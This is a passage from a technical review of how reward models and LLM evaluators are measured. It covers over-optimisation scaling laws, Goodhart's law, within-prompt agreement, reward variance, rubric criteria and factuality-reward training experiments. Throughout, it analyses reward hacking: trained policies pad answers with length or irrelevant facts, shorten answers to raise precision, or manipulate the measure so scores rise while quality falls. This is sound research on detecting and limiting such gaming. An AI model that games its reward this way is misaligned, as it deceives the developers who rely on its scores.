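*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that a policy can gain at most √(2 × KL) standard deviations if the qualities of the possible answers are independent and normally distributed. A policy trained with an imperfect evaluator gains a fraction r of that maximum.

The score itself overstates the gain, because choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors. If the score is quality plus independent normal noise, the share of a rise in score that is real is

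Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)),

which equals r². Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, connect this share to pairwise accuracy. They calculate the relationship numerically, but it also has a simple form: accuracy = ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation r | Share of the score gain that is real |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 10% |
| 75% | 0.71 | 50% |
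| 90% | 0.95 | 90% |

These results depend on the normal distribution. Suppose an evaluator is perfect except that one answer in 100, whatever its quality, gets a score of 5, far above any genuine score. Its correlation with quality is still 0.89. With 16 answers, there is a 15% chance that at least one has the false score, and choosing the highest-scored answer raises quality by 1.5 on average. With 256 answers, the chance is 92%, and the gain falls to about 0.2 because the chosen answer is usually one with the false score.

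### How a small bias can reverse the result

Random noise is the milder kind of error. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split an evaluator's score into three parts:

score = quality + bias + noise.

The bias is the part of the error that depends on features of the answer, such as its length or a flattering tone. In these terms, reward hacking is a rise in average bias during training while average quality stalls or falls.

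A bias can be too small to show up in an agreement study and still do this. Let x be the length of an answer, in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that

quality = q₀ − 0.1x

score = quality + 0.2x + noise = q₀ + 0.1x + noise.

Here q₀ stands for everything about quality apart from length and has a standard deviation of 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, and q₀, x and the noise are independent. Readers slightly dislike long answers, while the evaluator slightly favours them. The variance of quality is 1.01, the variance of the score is 1.17 and their covariance is 0.99, so the correlation is

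0.99 / √(1.01 × 1.17) = 0.91.

Most studies would report that as excellent agreement. But if training makes the answers 10 standard deviations longer and changes nothing else, the average score rises by 1 and average quality falls by 1.

Best-of-N would hardly ever have this problem. The best-scoring of 16 answers is only 0.16 standard deviations longer than average, which lowers quality by less than 0.02, while the total gain is 1.6. The policy almost never writes an answer 10 standard deviations longer than usual, so there is rarely one to select. Reinforcement learning can reach that length because each update starts from the answers that previous updates made more common.

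Whether it gets there depends on how easily the policy can improve in other ways. In the invented training run below, the policy gets better at the task until it reaches the limit of its ability, but after that it can still write longer answers.

| Stage of training | Change in q₀ | Change in length x | Change in score | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | +1.0 | +1 | +1.1 | +0.9 |
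| Limit of ability reached | +1.5 | +2 | +1.7 | +1.3 |
| Later | +1.5 | +10 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| Much later | +1.5 | +20 | +3.5 | −0.5 |

The score rises at every stage, so a developer who watches only the score sees no sign of trouble.

Agreement would also change during such a run. Suppose that late in training the answers differ little in q₀ (standard deviation 0.2) but a lot in length (standard deviation 3). The same two formulas then give a correlation of −0.26 instead of 0.91. A correlation depends on the set of answers as well as on the evaluator, so it can change when training replaces the answers, even if the evaluator stays the same.

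Removing every such bias is probably unrealistic. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that, apart from trivial cases, a reward is "unhackable" only if it ranks all possible policies in the same order as true quality does. Real evaluators fall well short of that, so the practical question is how far training can go before quality starts to drop.

### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

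The general idea is much older than language models. Goodhart's law states: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, apply a classification of its causes by Manheim and Garrabrant to reward models:

- In the regressional form, selection favours lucky noise, as in the normal case above. Quality still rises, but by less than the score suggests.
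- In the extremal form, training moves the answers outside the range where the score and quality were related. Longer answers may be better up to a point and worse after it.
- In the causal form, a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but adding words does not make an answer informative.
- In the adversarial form, the policy actively manipulates the measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought their models too weak for this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

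Their experiment is the classic measurement of over-optimisation, the point at which pushing the score further lowers quality. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a small model and measured the result with the large one, whose score they call the gold score. With d = √KL as the distance from the starting policy, the change in the gold score R fitted two formulas:

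best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the small reward model. Roughly, α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly its curve bends downwards as the policy moves away from where it started. Gao, Schulman and Hilton link β mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

Setting the slope to zero shows that the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain over the starting score is gone at twice the peak distance for best-of-N and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure, and they note that it probably fails close to the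 starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could move further from its starting point before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty, the standard safeguard, had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy.

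The problem also occurs with methods that don't use reinforcement learning, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also describes these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences, although a quadratic curve fitted about equally well.

Better training data for the reward model delays the peak, but the benefit grows slowly. In the model used by Aouad and colleagues, the largest possible gain grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. In their experiments, which again used a large reward model in place of people, √(log M) explained 95–99% of the variation in the best gold score, though log M did nearly as well. The experiments only selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

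None of these studies measured the outcome with human ratings or used an evaluator with a rubric. They are relevant here because their curves rise and then fall. Finding the point at which a given rubric's score stops being useful requires experiments with that rubric.

### Agreement across prompts and within one prompt

Much of an evaluator's published correlation with human raters may come from distinguishing easy prompts from hard ones. GRPO and best-of-N compare only answers to the same prompt, so that part of the correlation doesn't help them, even before training changes the answers.

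Suppose that 80% of the variance in both the human and the evaluator's scores lies between prompts, where the correlation is 0.95. The other 20% lies between answers to the same prompt, where the correlation is 0.4. The pooled correlation is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.84.

Both methods use only the part with the correlation of 0.4. A developer who relied on the pooled figure would expect 84% of the gain that a perfect evaluator would give, but would get 40%.

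Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this gap on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored the answers, and the dataset supplied the reference scores, which Landesberg treats as a stand-in for true quality. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47 when pooled across prompts and 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. By the same arithmetic as above, these differences account for about seven-eighths of the pooled correlation. Choosing the answer that GPT-5 scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have given.

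He then compared five other evaluators on 500 of the prompts.

| Evaluator | Pooled correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of the perfect gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

In every row, the share of the perfect gain is within six percentage points of the correlation within prompts. The rule r × m predicts this, although real scores have many ties and are far from normally distributed.

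The choice of test answers can inflate the pooled figure further. When Landesberg added one deliberately bad answer per prompt, GPT-5's correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although it was no better at separating the four ordinary answers. Many evaluator benchmarks include such bad answers, among them the Feedback Bench used for Prometheus. Recalibrating the five evaluators' scales to fit the reference scores also raised the pooled correlation, by 23% on average, but did not improve their selection of answers.

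In training, the answers being compared all come from one policy and may be more alike than those in the main test. Landesberg tested answers from a single policy on 24 prompts, with GPT-5.2's scores as the reference. The pooled correlation was 0.70, but the evaluator achieved only 2.2% of the possible gain. He presents this as a pilot, and 24 prompts are too few for a precise estimate. The result is still a reason for developers to measure agreement on several answers from the policy they intend to train.

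### Scores that barely differ

An evaluator can rank every answer to a prompt correctly and still be a poor source of rewards. Suppose it gives four answers the scores 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503. The order is perfect, but the scores say almost nothing about how much better the best answer is. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows that this matters in reinforcement learning. The paper defines reward variance as the variance of the scores among answers that the policy is likely to give to the same prompt. For ordinary policy-gradient training, it proves that the time needed to raise quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

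(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance to a thousandth of its value raises this minimum time tenfold, because the gradient, which training uses to update the policy, shrinks with the variance.

Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly can be fast if it gives one good answer a much higher score than the rest. A single accuracy figure also cannot show which reward model works best for a given policy, because the same model may give one policy's answers widely different scores and another's nearly the same score.

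The paper tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, again with a large reward model as the true measure of quality. One of the training rewards was this true measure with the gaps between answers' scores shrunk but their order unchanged. The policy improved more slowly with it than with reward models that ranked only 59–66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. Across the handful of rewards tested, improvement after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. A combination of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The less accurate rewards lost their advantage with longer training, when quality levelled off sooner and could fall. Accuracy still protects against reward hacking, while variance mainly affects how fast the policy improves.

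GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so a small spread alone does not weaken the update. Exact ties remain a problem because rescaling cannot separate them.

For pass-or-fail scores, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the size of the update from a prompt is still proportional to the standard deviation, which is √(k(G − k))/G when k of G answers pass. With eight answers, it is 0.5 when four pass, 0.33 when one passes and 0 when all or none pass. A lone failure gets a large advantage, but the prompt as a whole has less influence. If each answer has probability p of passing, the chance that a group has no effect is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a criterion that the policy meets 90% of the time, 43% of groups of eight would have no effect. In a training run on mathematics problems, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found no variation in the group's rewards at 59% of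 steps, and the share grew during training.

### What separate criteria change

Splitting the score into criteria can reduce ties, because two answers that differ on one criterion get different totals unless differences on other criteria cancel it out. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check whether sources support claims, makes this argument for rewards with several components. But the variation in scores may come from something unimportant. Early in SEVA's training, much of it came from whether the output followed the required format.

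Separate criteria can also average out noise. Suppose each of k criterion scores equals the quality of the answer plus an error with variance 1, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of the k scores then has an error variance of

1/k + (1 − 1/k)ρ.

If quality and the error in each criterion both have a variance of 1, a single criterion has a correlation of 0.71 with quality. The average of ten criteria with independent errors reaches 0.95. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, ten criteria reach only 0.85 and a hundred only 0.87, because the shared part of the error doesn't average out. Hu and colleagues' damage tests suggest that shared errors are common, since one conflicting fact lowered the scores on all 11 criteria.

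A shared bias is worse than shared noise, because better agreement can hide it. Suppose we replace the single score in the length example with the average of ten criteria, each with the same bias of 0.2x and independent noise. Averaging cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 0.4 to 0.13 and raises the correlation with quality from 0.91 to 0.97. But the bias is still 0.2x, so making the answers 10 standard deviations longer still raises the score by 1 and lowers quality by 1. Criteria with different biases would do better, since some of the biases might cancel.

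A rubric can also fail when the evaluator judges every criterion perfectly, if the rubric leaves something out. Suppose an answer to a medical question has room for ten sentences. It can spend them on the treatment, which the rubric covers, or on warning signs, which it doesn't. Let a be the number of sentences on treatment and b the number on warning signs, and suppose each extra sentence on a subject adds less than the one before, so that

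quality = √a + √b

score = √a.

An even split gives a quality of 4.47 and a score of 2.24. If training moves all ten sentences to the treatment, the score rises to 3.16 and quality falls to 3.16. Before training, the score might agree well with human ratings, because models that explain treatments well tend to cover warning signs too. Training removes this correlation because each sentence on warning signs now reduces the reward.

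Gao, Schulman and Hilton cite a theoretical result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell for cases like this. Under certain conditions, optimising a measure that omits some relevant features leads to an unlimited loss of quality, whatever method is used. In the medical example, the loss is limited because the answer has only ten sentences. A criterion for warning signs would prevent this loss, but only if whoever writes the rubric thinks to include it before training starts.

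## Whether better agreement predicts better trained models

The calculations above show that an evaluator can agree well with people on fixed responses and still train a worse policy, but they don't show how often this happens in practice. Some researchers have tested whether better agreement goes with better results by measuring the agreement of many evaluators and using each one to train a policy or select answers. Most of this work uses reward models that output a single number per response, without a rubric or written reasoning.

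### Nine reward models and human votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge the trained policies. They trained nine copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO, each using a different reward model. The starting model first wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the reward model's top-scoring answer became the preferred one, and an answer from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The drawn ranks were the same for all nine reward models, so the runs differed only in how the answers were scored.

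The researchers then ran the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, together with the starting model and two other Llama models. Users cast 12,190 votes, which the researchers converted into Arena scores. A 44-point lead in these scores means winning about 56% of the votes that are not ties.

They also measured how well each reward model agreed with 16,038 earlier Arena votes on answers by 20 other models. The table shows two of their measures: pairwise accuracy on these votes, and the rank correlation between the reward model's and the users' rankings of the 20 models.

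| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
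| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The starting model scored 1178, and each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Four of the nine reward models therefore produced policies that users liked no better than the starting model.

Of all the measures the researchers tried, accuracy best predicted the trained models' Arena scores, with a Pearson correlation of 0.71 across the nine reward models in the table. The rank correlation had almost no predictive value (−0.05). Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 models almost exactly as users did, but it had the lowest accuracy on single votes, and the policy trained with it did not improve. Accuracy and DPO both depend on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt.

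However, accuracy on human votes was far from a complete guide to the trained models' Arena scores. A baseline that favours longer answers reached 59.8% accuracy, beating three of the nine reward models. One of those three, OffsetBias, still trained a policy that scored 22 points above the starting model. OffsetBias did better on a different test, choosing between a right and a wrong answer by the same model. It was correct 64% of the time, second only to Athene-RM-70B among the nine. Across all nine, though, accuracy on human votes predicted the Arena scores better than this test did.

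These correlations are very uncertain because they come from only nine reward models. The calculation used earlier for Prometheus gives a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.71. Frick and colleagues report 0.77 for their benchmark, but they compared dozens of combinations of measures and prompt categories, and the best correlation among so many is likely to be high partly by chance.

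#### The older benchmark

RewardBench, then the standard test for reward models, has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Among the top reward models in this experiment, higher RewardBench scores correlated with lower Arena scores. Frick and colleagues criticise such benchmarks for using deliberately worsened answers as the rejected ones, because those answers' flaws differ from the mistakes a policy makes in training.

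The choice of reward models may also have contributed to the negative correlation. All of them were popular models with high RewardBench scores, and the remaining differences between their scores may be a poor measure of quality. The correlation is a good reason not to choose between top reward models by their RewardBench scores, but it doesn't show that the benchmark fails to identify bad ones.

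#### The weakest category

Frick and colleagues also divided the human votes into six categories, such as coding, mathematics and easy prompts. They standardized the scores in each category to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then compared several ways of combining them. For nearly every measure, a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the outcome better than its average or highest score did. The highest correlation for accuracy was 0.80.

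Suppose reward model A scores 0.5 in five categories and −2 in coding, while reward model B scores 0 in all six. A has the higher average, 0.08 against 0, but B has the higher minimum. The researchers suggest B would be the better choice because a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak during training.

That explanation suits reinforcement learning better than this experiment, where the answers were written before training and the policy could not search for weaknesses. It may simply be that a reward model that is bad at coding mislabels many coding pairs, and the policy learns from the wrong labels. Either way, a developer should look at an evaluator's agreement in each category as well as the average. The same may apply to the criteria in a rubric, although this experiment did not test that.

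### Good at selecting answers, no better for training

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder successor to RewardBench and compared scores on it with results from best-of-N and reinforcement learning. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

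In the best-of-N experiment, 113 reward models each chose one of 16 answers to each prompt. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the prompts came from seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. The researchers used a fairly weak model because stronger models got most of the 16 answers right, so choosing among them made little difference. The benchmark might therefore predict results less well for a strong policy.

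They then trained the same Tulu model with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that, like GRPO, keeps scoring new answers from the policy as it changes. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table groups the reward models by whether they matched the policy. A matched reward model came from the Tulu family, and its training data included prompts from the same collection as the PPO prompts.

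| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, strong | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched, weak | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu family, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Among the nine strong, matched reward models, the benchmark score made no visible difference to training. The best PPO result, 60.7, came from the reward model with the second-lowest score (55.5). The model with the lowest score (49.8) led to a PPO result of 60.2, compared with 59.8 for the model with the highest score. Across the nine models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.71 with the best-of-16 result but at −0.26 with the PPO result. The PPO results are so close together that much of their variation may be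 noise.

Adding the three weak reward models changes the correlation with PPO from −0.26 to 0.88, so better agreement does help up to a point. A reward model that scores very poorly on the benchmark produces a poor policy, and the worst one lowered the average from 54.1 to 38.0. However, some of the weak models were trained on deliberately reversed preferences, a much larger defect than a developer would normally have to detect.

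Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) for each reward model over various training settings. This sensibly measures what a reward model can achieve, but it hides any decline later in training. Differences in accuracy may matter more to a developer who trains for longer and has no independent test to show when to stop.

#### A reward model from a different family

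The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 answers, but they were among the least useful for PPO. The highest scorer, at 72.6, raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points, while each of the nine strong, matched reward models raised it by more than 5. Repeating these runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not close the gap.

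Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct derive from the same base model, yet they were a poor match. The researchers conclude that a developer should apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of using the reward model itself.

They do not establish why the match matters. Reward models score text from their own family slightly higher, but that alone doesn't explain why training would fail. The best-of-16 answers came from the same model that PPO started from, and the Llama-based reward models judged them very well, so the problem probably began when training changed the answers. If so, a test on the starting policy's answers could not have revealed it.

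The finding may matter for prompted evaluators, because a developer who uses GPT-4 to grade a small open model always has this kind of mismatch. Whether this mismatch does the same harm is unknown. Malik and colleagues trained only with reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy.

### When only random errors differ

Real reward models differ in size, training data and family, so the effect of accuracy is hard to isolate. For a more controlled comparison, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true measure of quality and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs.

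For each pair, they optimised one policy against the substitute and another directly against the true measure, using the same settings. The outcome was the share of the possible improvement that the substitute achieved:

(quality with the substitute − starting quality) / (quality with the true measure − starting quality).

If quality starts at 2 and rises to 6 with training on the true measure but to 5 with training on the substitute, the share is 3/4, because the substitute yields a gain of 3 points and the true measure a gain of 4.

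The substitute's accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak because substitutes with similar accuracy could give quite different results. As selection became stronger, quality hardly fell when one reward model was the true measure, but it fell for nearly every substitute when another was, although the accuracies were similar.

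The ten reward models differed only in the amount of random error in their training labels. Real evaluators also differ in their biases, so the correlations for them may be even lower.

#### Choosing a better test set

The correlation also depends on which answers the accuracy test uses. Accuracy was most informative for best-of-N when each pair consisted of a middling answer and a poor one, and for PPO when each pair consisted of a very good answer and a middling one. The researchers attribute this to PPO changing the policy more, so that its later answers are mostly good and the reward model has to distinguish between good answers. A test set that pairs good answers with obviously bad ones is therefore a poor predictor of how well a reward model will work in reinforcement learning.

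Using answers from the policy itself had no consistent benefit. It raised the correlation for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65 but lowered it for best-of-N from 0.75 to 0.64. This seems to conflict with Landesberg's pilot, where an evaluator did far worse on answers from a single policy than its pooled correlation suggested. The evaluators may explain the difference. Random label errors probably affect judgments of every model's answers about equally, so the source of the answers matters less here than it would for evaluators with different biases.

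Testing with five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation between accuracy and the PPO result from 0.64 to 0.67. When the researchers kept the number of human comparisons constant, the extra answers no longer raised this correlation significantly.

The subject of the prompts mattered too, but only for best-of-N. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the best-of-N results in mathematics, but only at 0.15 with the PPO results. Best-of-N treats each prompt separately, while PPO trains one policy on all of them, so a bad reward for one subject may affect the answers on another.

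### Prompted evaluators

The policies in these three studies all learned from trained reward models. Frick and colleagues also measured the accuracy of prompted evaluators. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with 67.7% of the human votes and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 67.3%, compared with 66.6% for the best reward model. Accuracy varied widely with the prompt. Claude 3.5 chose the correct solution to a mathematics problem 86% of the time with one prompt and 63% with another. But the researchers did not train policies with these evaluators, so they could not test whether the extra accuracy would have improved the policies.

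*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the subject of fine-grained evaluation. Its benchmark, JETTS, tests ten language models trained as evaluators, including two versions of Prometheus 2. The evaluators help another model produce better answers in mathematics, coding and instruction following, without any further training of that model.

In the simplest task, the evaluator picks one of ten answers to a prompt. One of the ten is the model's greedy answer, which it produces by always taking the most probable next token, and the other nine involve some randomness. The evaluator's score is

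h = (result with the evaluator − result with the greedy answer) / (result with perfect choices − result with the greedy answer).

If the greedy answers are right 60% of the time, perfect choices would be right 80% of the time, and the evaluator's choices are right 63% of the time, h is 0.15. A negative score means the developer would have done better to use the greedy answers.

| Evaluator | Score for choosing among ten answers |
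|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 |
| Best reward model tested | 0.113 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | −0.079 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | −0.107 |
| Random choice | −0.193 |

Both versions of Prometheus 2 did better than a random choice but worse than using no evaluator. Six of the eight datasets are in mathematics or coding, which Kim and colleagues left out when they compared the first Prometheus with human raters. The result may therefore be better evidence about these subjects than about custom criteria in general. None of the ten evaluators reliably improved answers to coding problems, but even small ones could help a much larger model follow instructions.

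JETTS also shows that evaluators with similar scores on a conventional benchmark can differ widely in how well they choose among answers. Skywork-Critic 8B is only about four percentage points behind the 70B version on RewardBench, but its score for choosing among ten answers is less than a quarter of the 70B version's. Zhou and colleagues think this is because RewardBench pairs answers from different models, so an evaluator can often recognise the better one by its style. In JETTS, as in GRPO, all the answers to a prompt come from the same model. When the evaluators scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 instead of comparing pairs, answers often tied for the top score.

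Another task tested the written feedback. The model revised its answer nine times, each time after receiving the evaluator's score and comments, and the evaluator then chose the best of the ten versions. For every evaluator that could write comments, the result was on average 0.4–6% worse than the better of two simpler options, choosing among ten independent answers or keeping the greedy one. In FLASK, asking GPT-4 for comments improved its agreement with people, but JETTS suggests that such comments may be of little use to the model that receives them.

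## Training experiments that reward supported facts

Most of the policies described so far learned from reward models that score a whole answer. Researchers have also trained policies on fact-by-fact scores since 2023, the year FActScore appeared. If automatic and human fact-checkers still agree about the trained policies' answers, these policies should make fewer false statements. They should also still answer the question, which FActScore doesn't measure.

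### Preference pairs from fact scores

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used fact scores to build preference pairs for DPO. They had Meta's Llama 1 write ten short biographies of each of 355 well-known people. For each of 200 medical conditions, it also answered six questions six times each. GPT-3.5 split each text into claims, and a small Llama model checked them against Wikipedia. The researchers then paired texts written for the same prompt and marked the one with the larger share of supported claims as preferred. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set yielded up to 13,320 pairs without human labels.

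A second version of the method did not use Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the fraction of those answers that gave the most common answer. This score measures how sure the model is about the subject, not whether the claim is right. For example, if a biography dated the Corvel Bridge to 1961 and the model answered "1957" in 18 of 20 attempts, the claim would still score 0.9.

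Training on the Wikipedia-based pairs produced an error rate 58% lower than that of Llama-2-Chat, Meta's chat model of the same size, in biographies and 40% lower in medical answers. The published version, *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2024), gives these reductions as 53% and 50%. Only these pairs increased the number of correct facts and reduced the number of incorrect ones on both tasks.

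Tian and colleagues computed these figures with FActScore, which they had also used to choose the pairs, so the policy could have scored well by exploiting the evaluator's mistakes. They therefore also hired people to check answers against Wikipedia, and these raters found the tuned models more accurate than the same models before factuality training.

DPO raises the probability of the whole preferred answer, including any false facts in it. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by labelling each sentence. The policy then learns only from the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

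### Precision, detail and relevance

Online reinforcement learning scores new answers as the policy changes, which gives the policy more opportunity to find shortcuts. The simplest way to raise precision is to say less, because one fact is much easier to get right than fifty. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that their policy said less when they optimised only for factuality. Rewarding more facts can lead a policy to add irrelevant ones. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one of their early policies replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

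Their reward therefore has three terms. For an answer with T claims, of which S have support, it is

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μw.

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each additional fact worth less than the one before. In the third, w is 1 if an evaluator prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

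Suppose the policy writes three answers to the request for a biography of Ilse Marant. The first contains ten facts, seven of them supported. The second contains three facts, all supported. The third contains 20 trivial supported facts, for instance that engineers design things. Suppose also that the evaluator prefers only the first answer to the reference model's. With λ = 0.1, the rewards are:

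| Answer | Precision alone | Three terms, μ = 0.1 | Three terms, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten facts, seven supported | 0.70 | 0.94 | 1.34 |
| Three facts, all supported | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Twenty trivial facts, all supported | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

Precision alone ranks the informative answer last. With both weights at 0.1, the highest values that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested, it ranks above the short answer but below the padded one. It ranks first only if μ is above about 0.41. The relevance term can still determine the ranking when answers have similar precision, which may be more common when they all come from one policy.

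#### Making the score fast enough

The researchers counted claims with VeriScore, a successor to FActScore that extracts only verifiable claims and checks them against web search results. The original program takes about two minutes per answer, which is far too slow for online training. They rewrote it to process all sentences in parallel, and did the same for the web searches and claim checks. With eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B on 32 GPUs, scoring an answer took less than five seconds.

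#### Results

The policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, was trained first on its own most accurate answers to about 3,000 prompts, then with GRPO on about 4,000 more prompts. The table compares the trained model with the original on six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

| Benchmark | Precision before and after | Supported facts before and after | Win rate |
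|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0%, 79.4% | 36.8, 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3%, 70.3% | 30.7, 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2%, 79.7% | 30.7, 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | 25.9%, 47.1% | 10.3, 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2%, 54.8% | 7.8, 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3%, 77.1% | 28.3, 34.3 | 52.8% |

Average precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the average win rate was 54.4%. The paper reports 23% more supported facts, although the benchmark figures in the table give an increase of about 20%. A policy trained with DPO on pairs chosen for precision had almost the same precision (67.8%) but a win rate of only 37.8%, so the two policies would have looked about equally good on precision alone.

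The researchers also trained policies with different combinations of terms.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported facts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
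| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

In this experiment, the precision term did not make the policy give fewer facts, perhaps partly because of the extra 1 in the denominator, which gives one correct fact out of one a score of 0.5 but ten out of ten a score of 0.91. Instead, the policy added facts that were less relevant to the question. Adding the detail term raised precision and the number of supported facts but produced the lowest win rate in the table, which is a clear case of reward hacking.

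The main model, whose results are in the first table, was rewarded only for precision and relevance. Its better win rate calls for some caution because the model was trained to do well in a similar comparison. During training, Llama 3.1 8B compared its answers with those of a reference model, and in the test GPT-4o, a different and stronger evaluator, made much the same comparison.

### A checklist for recall

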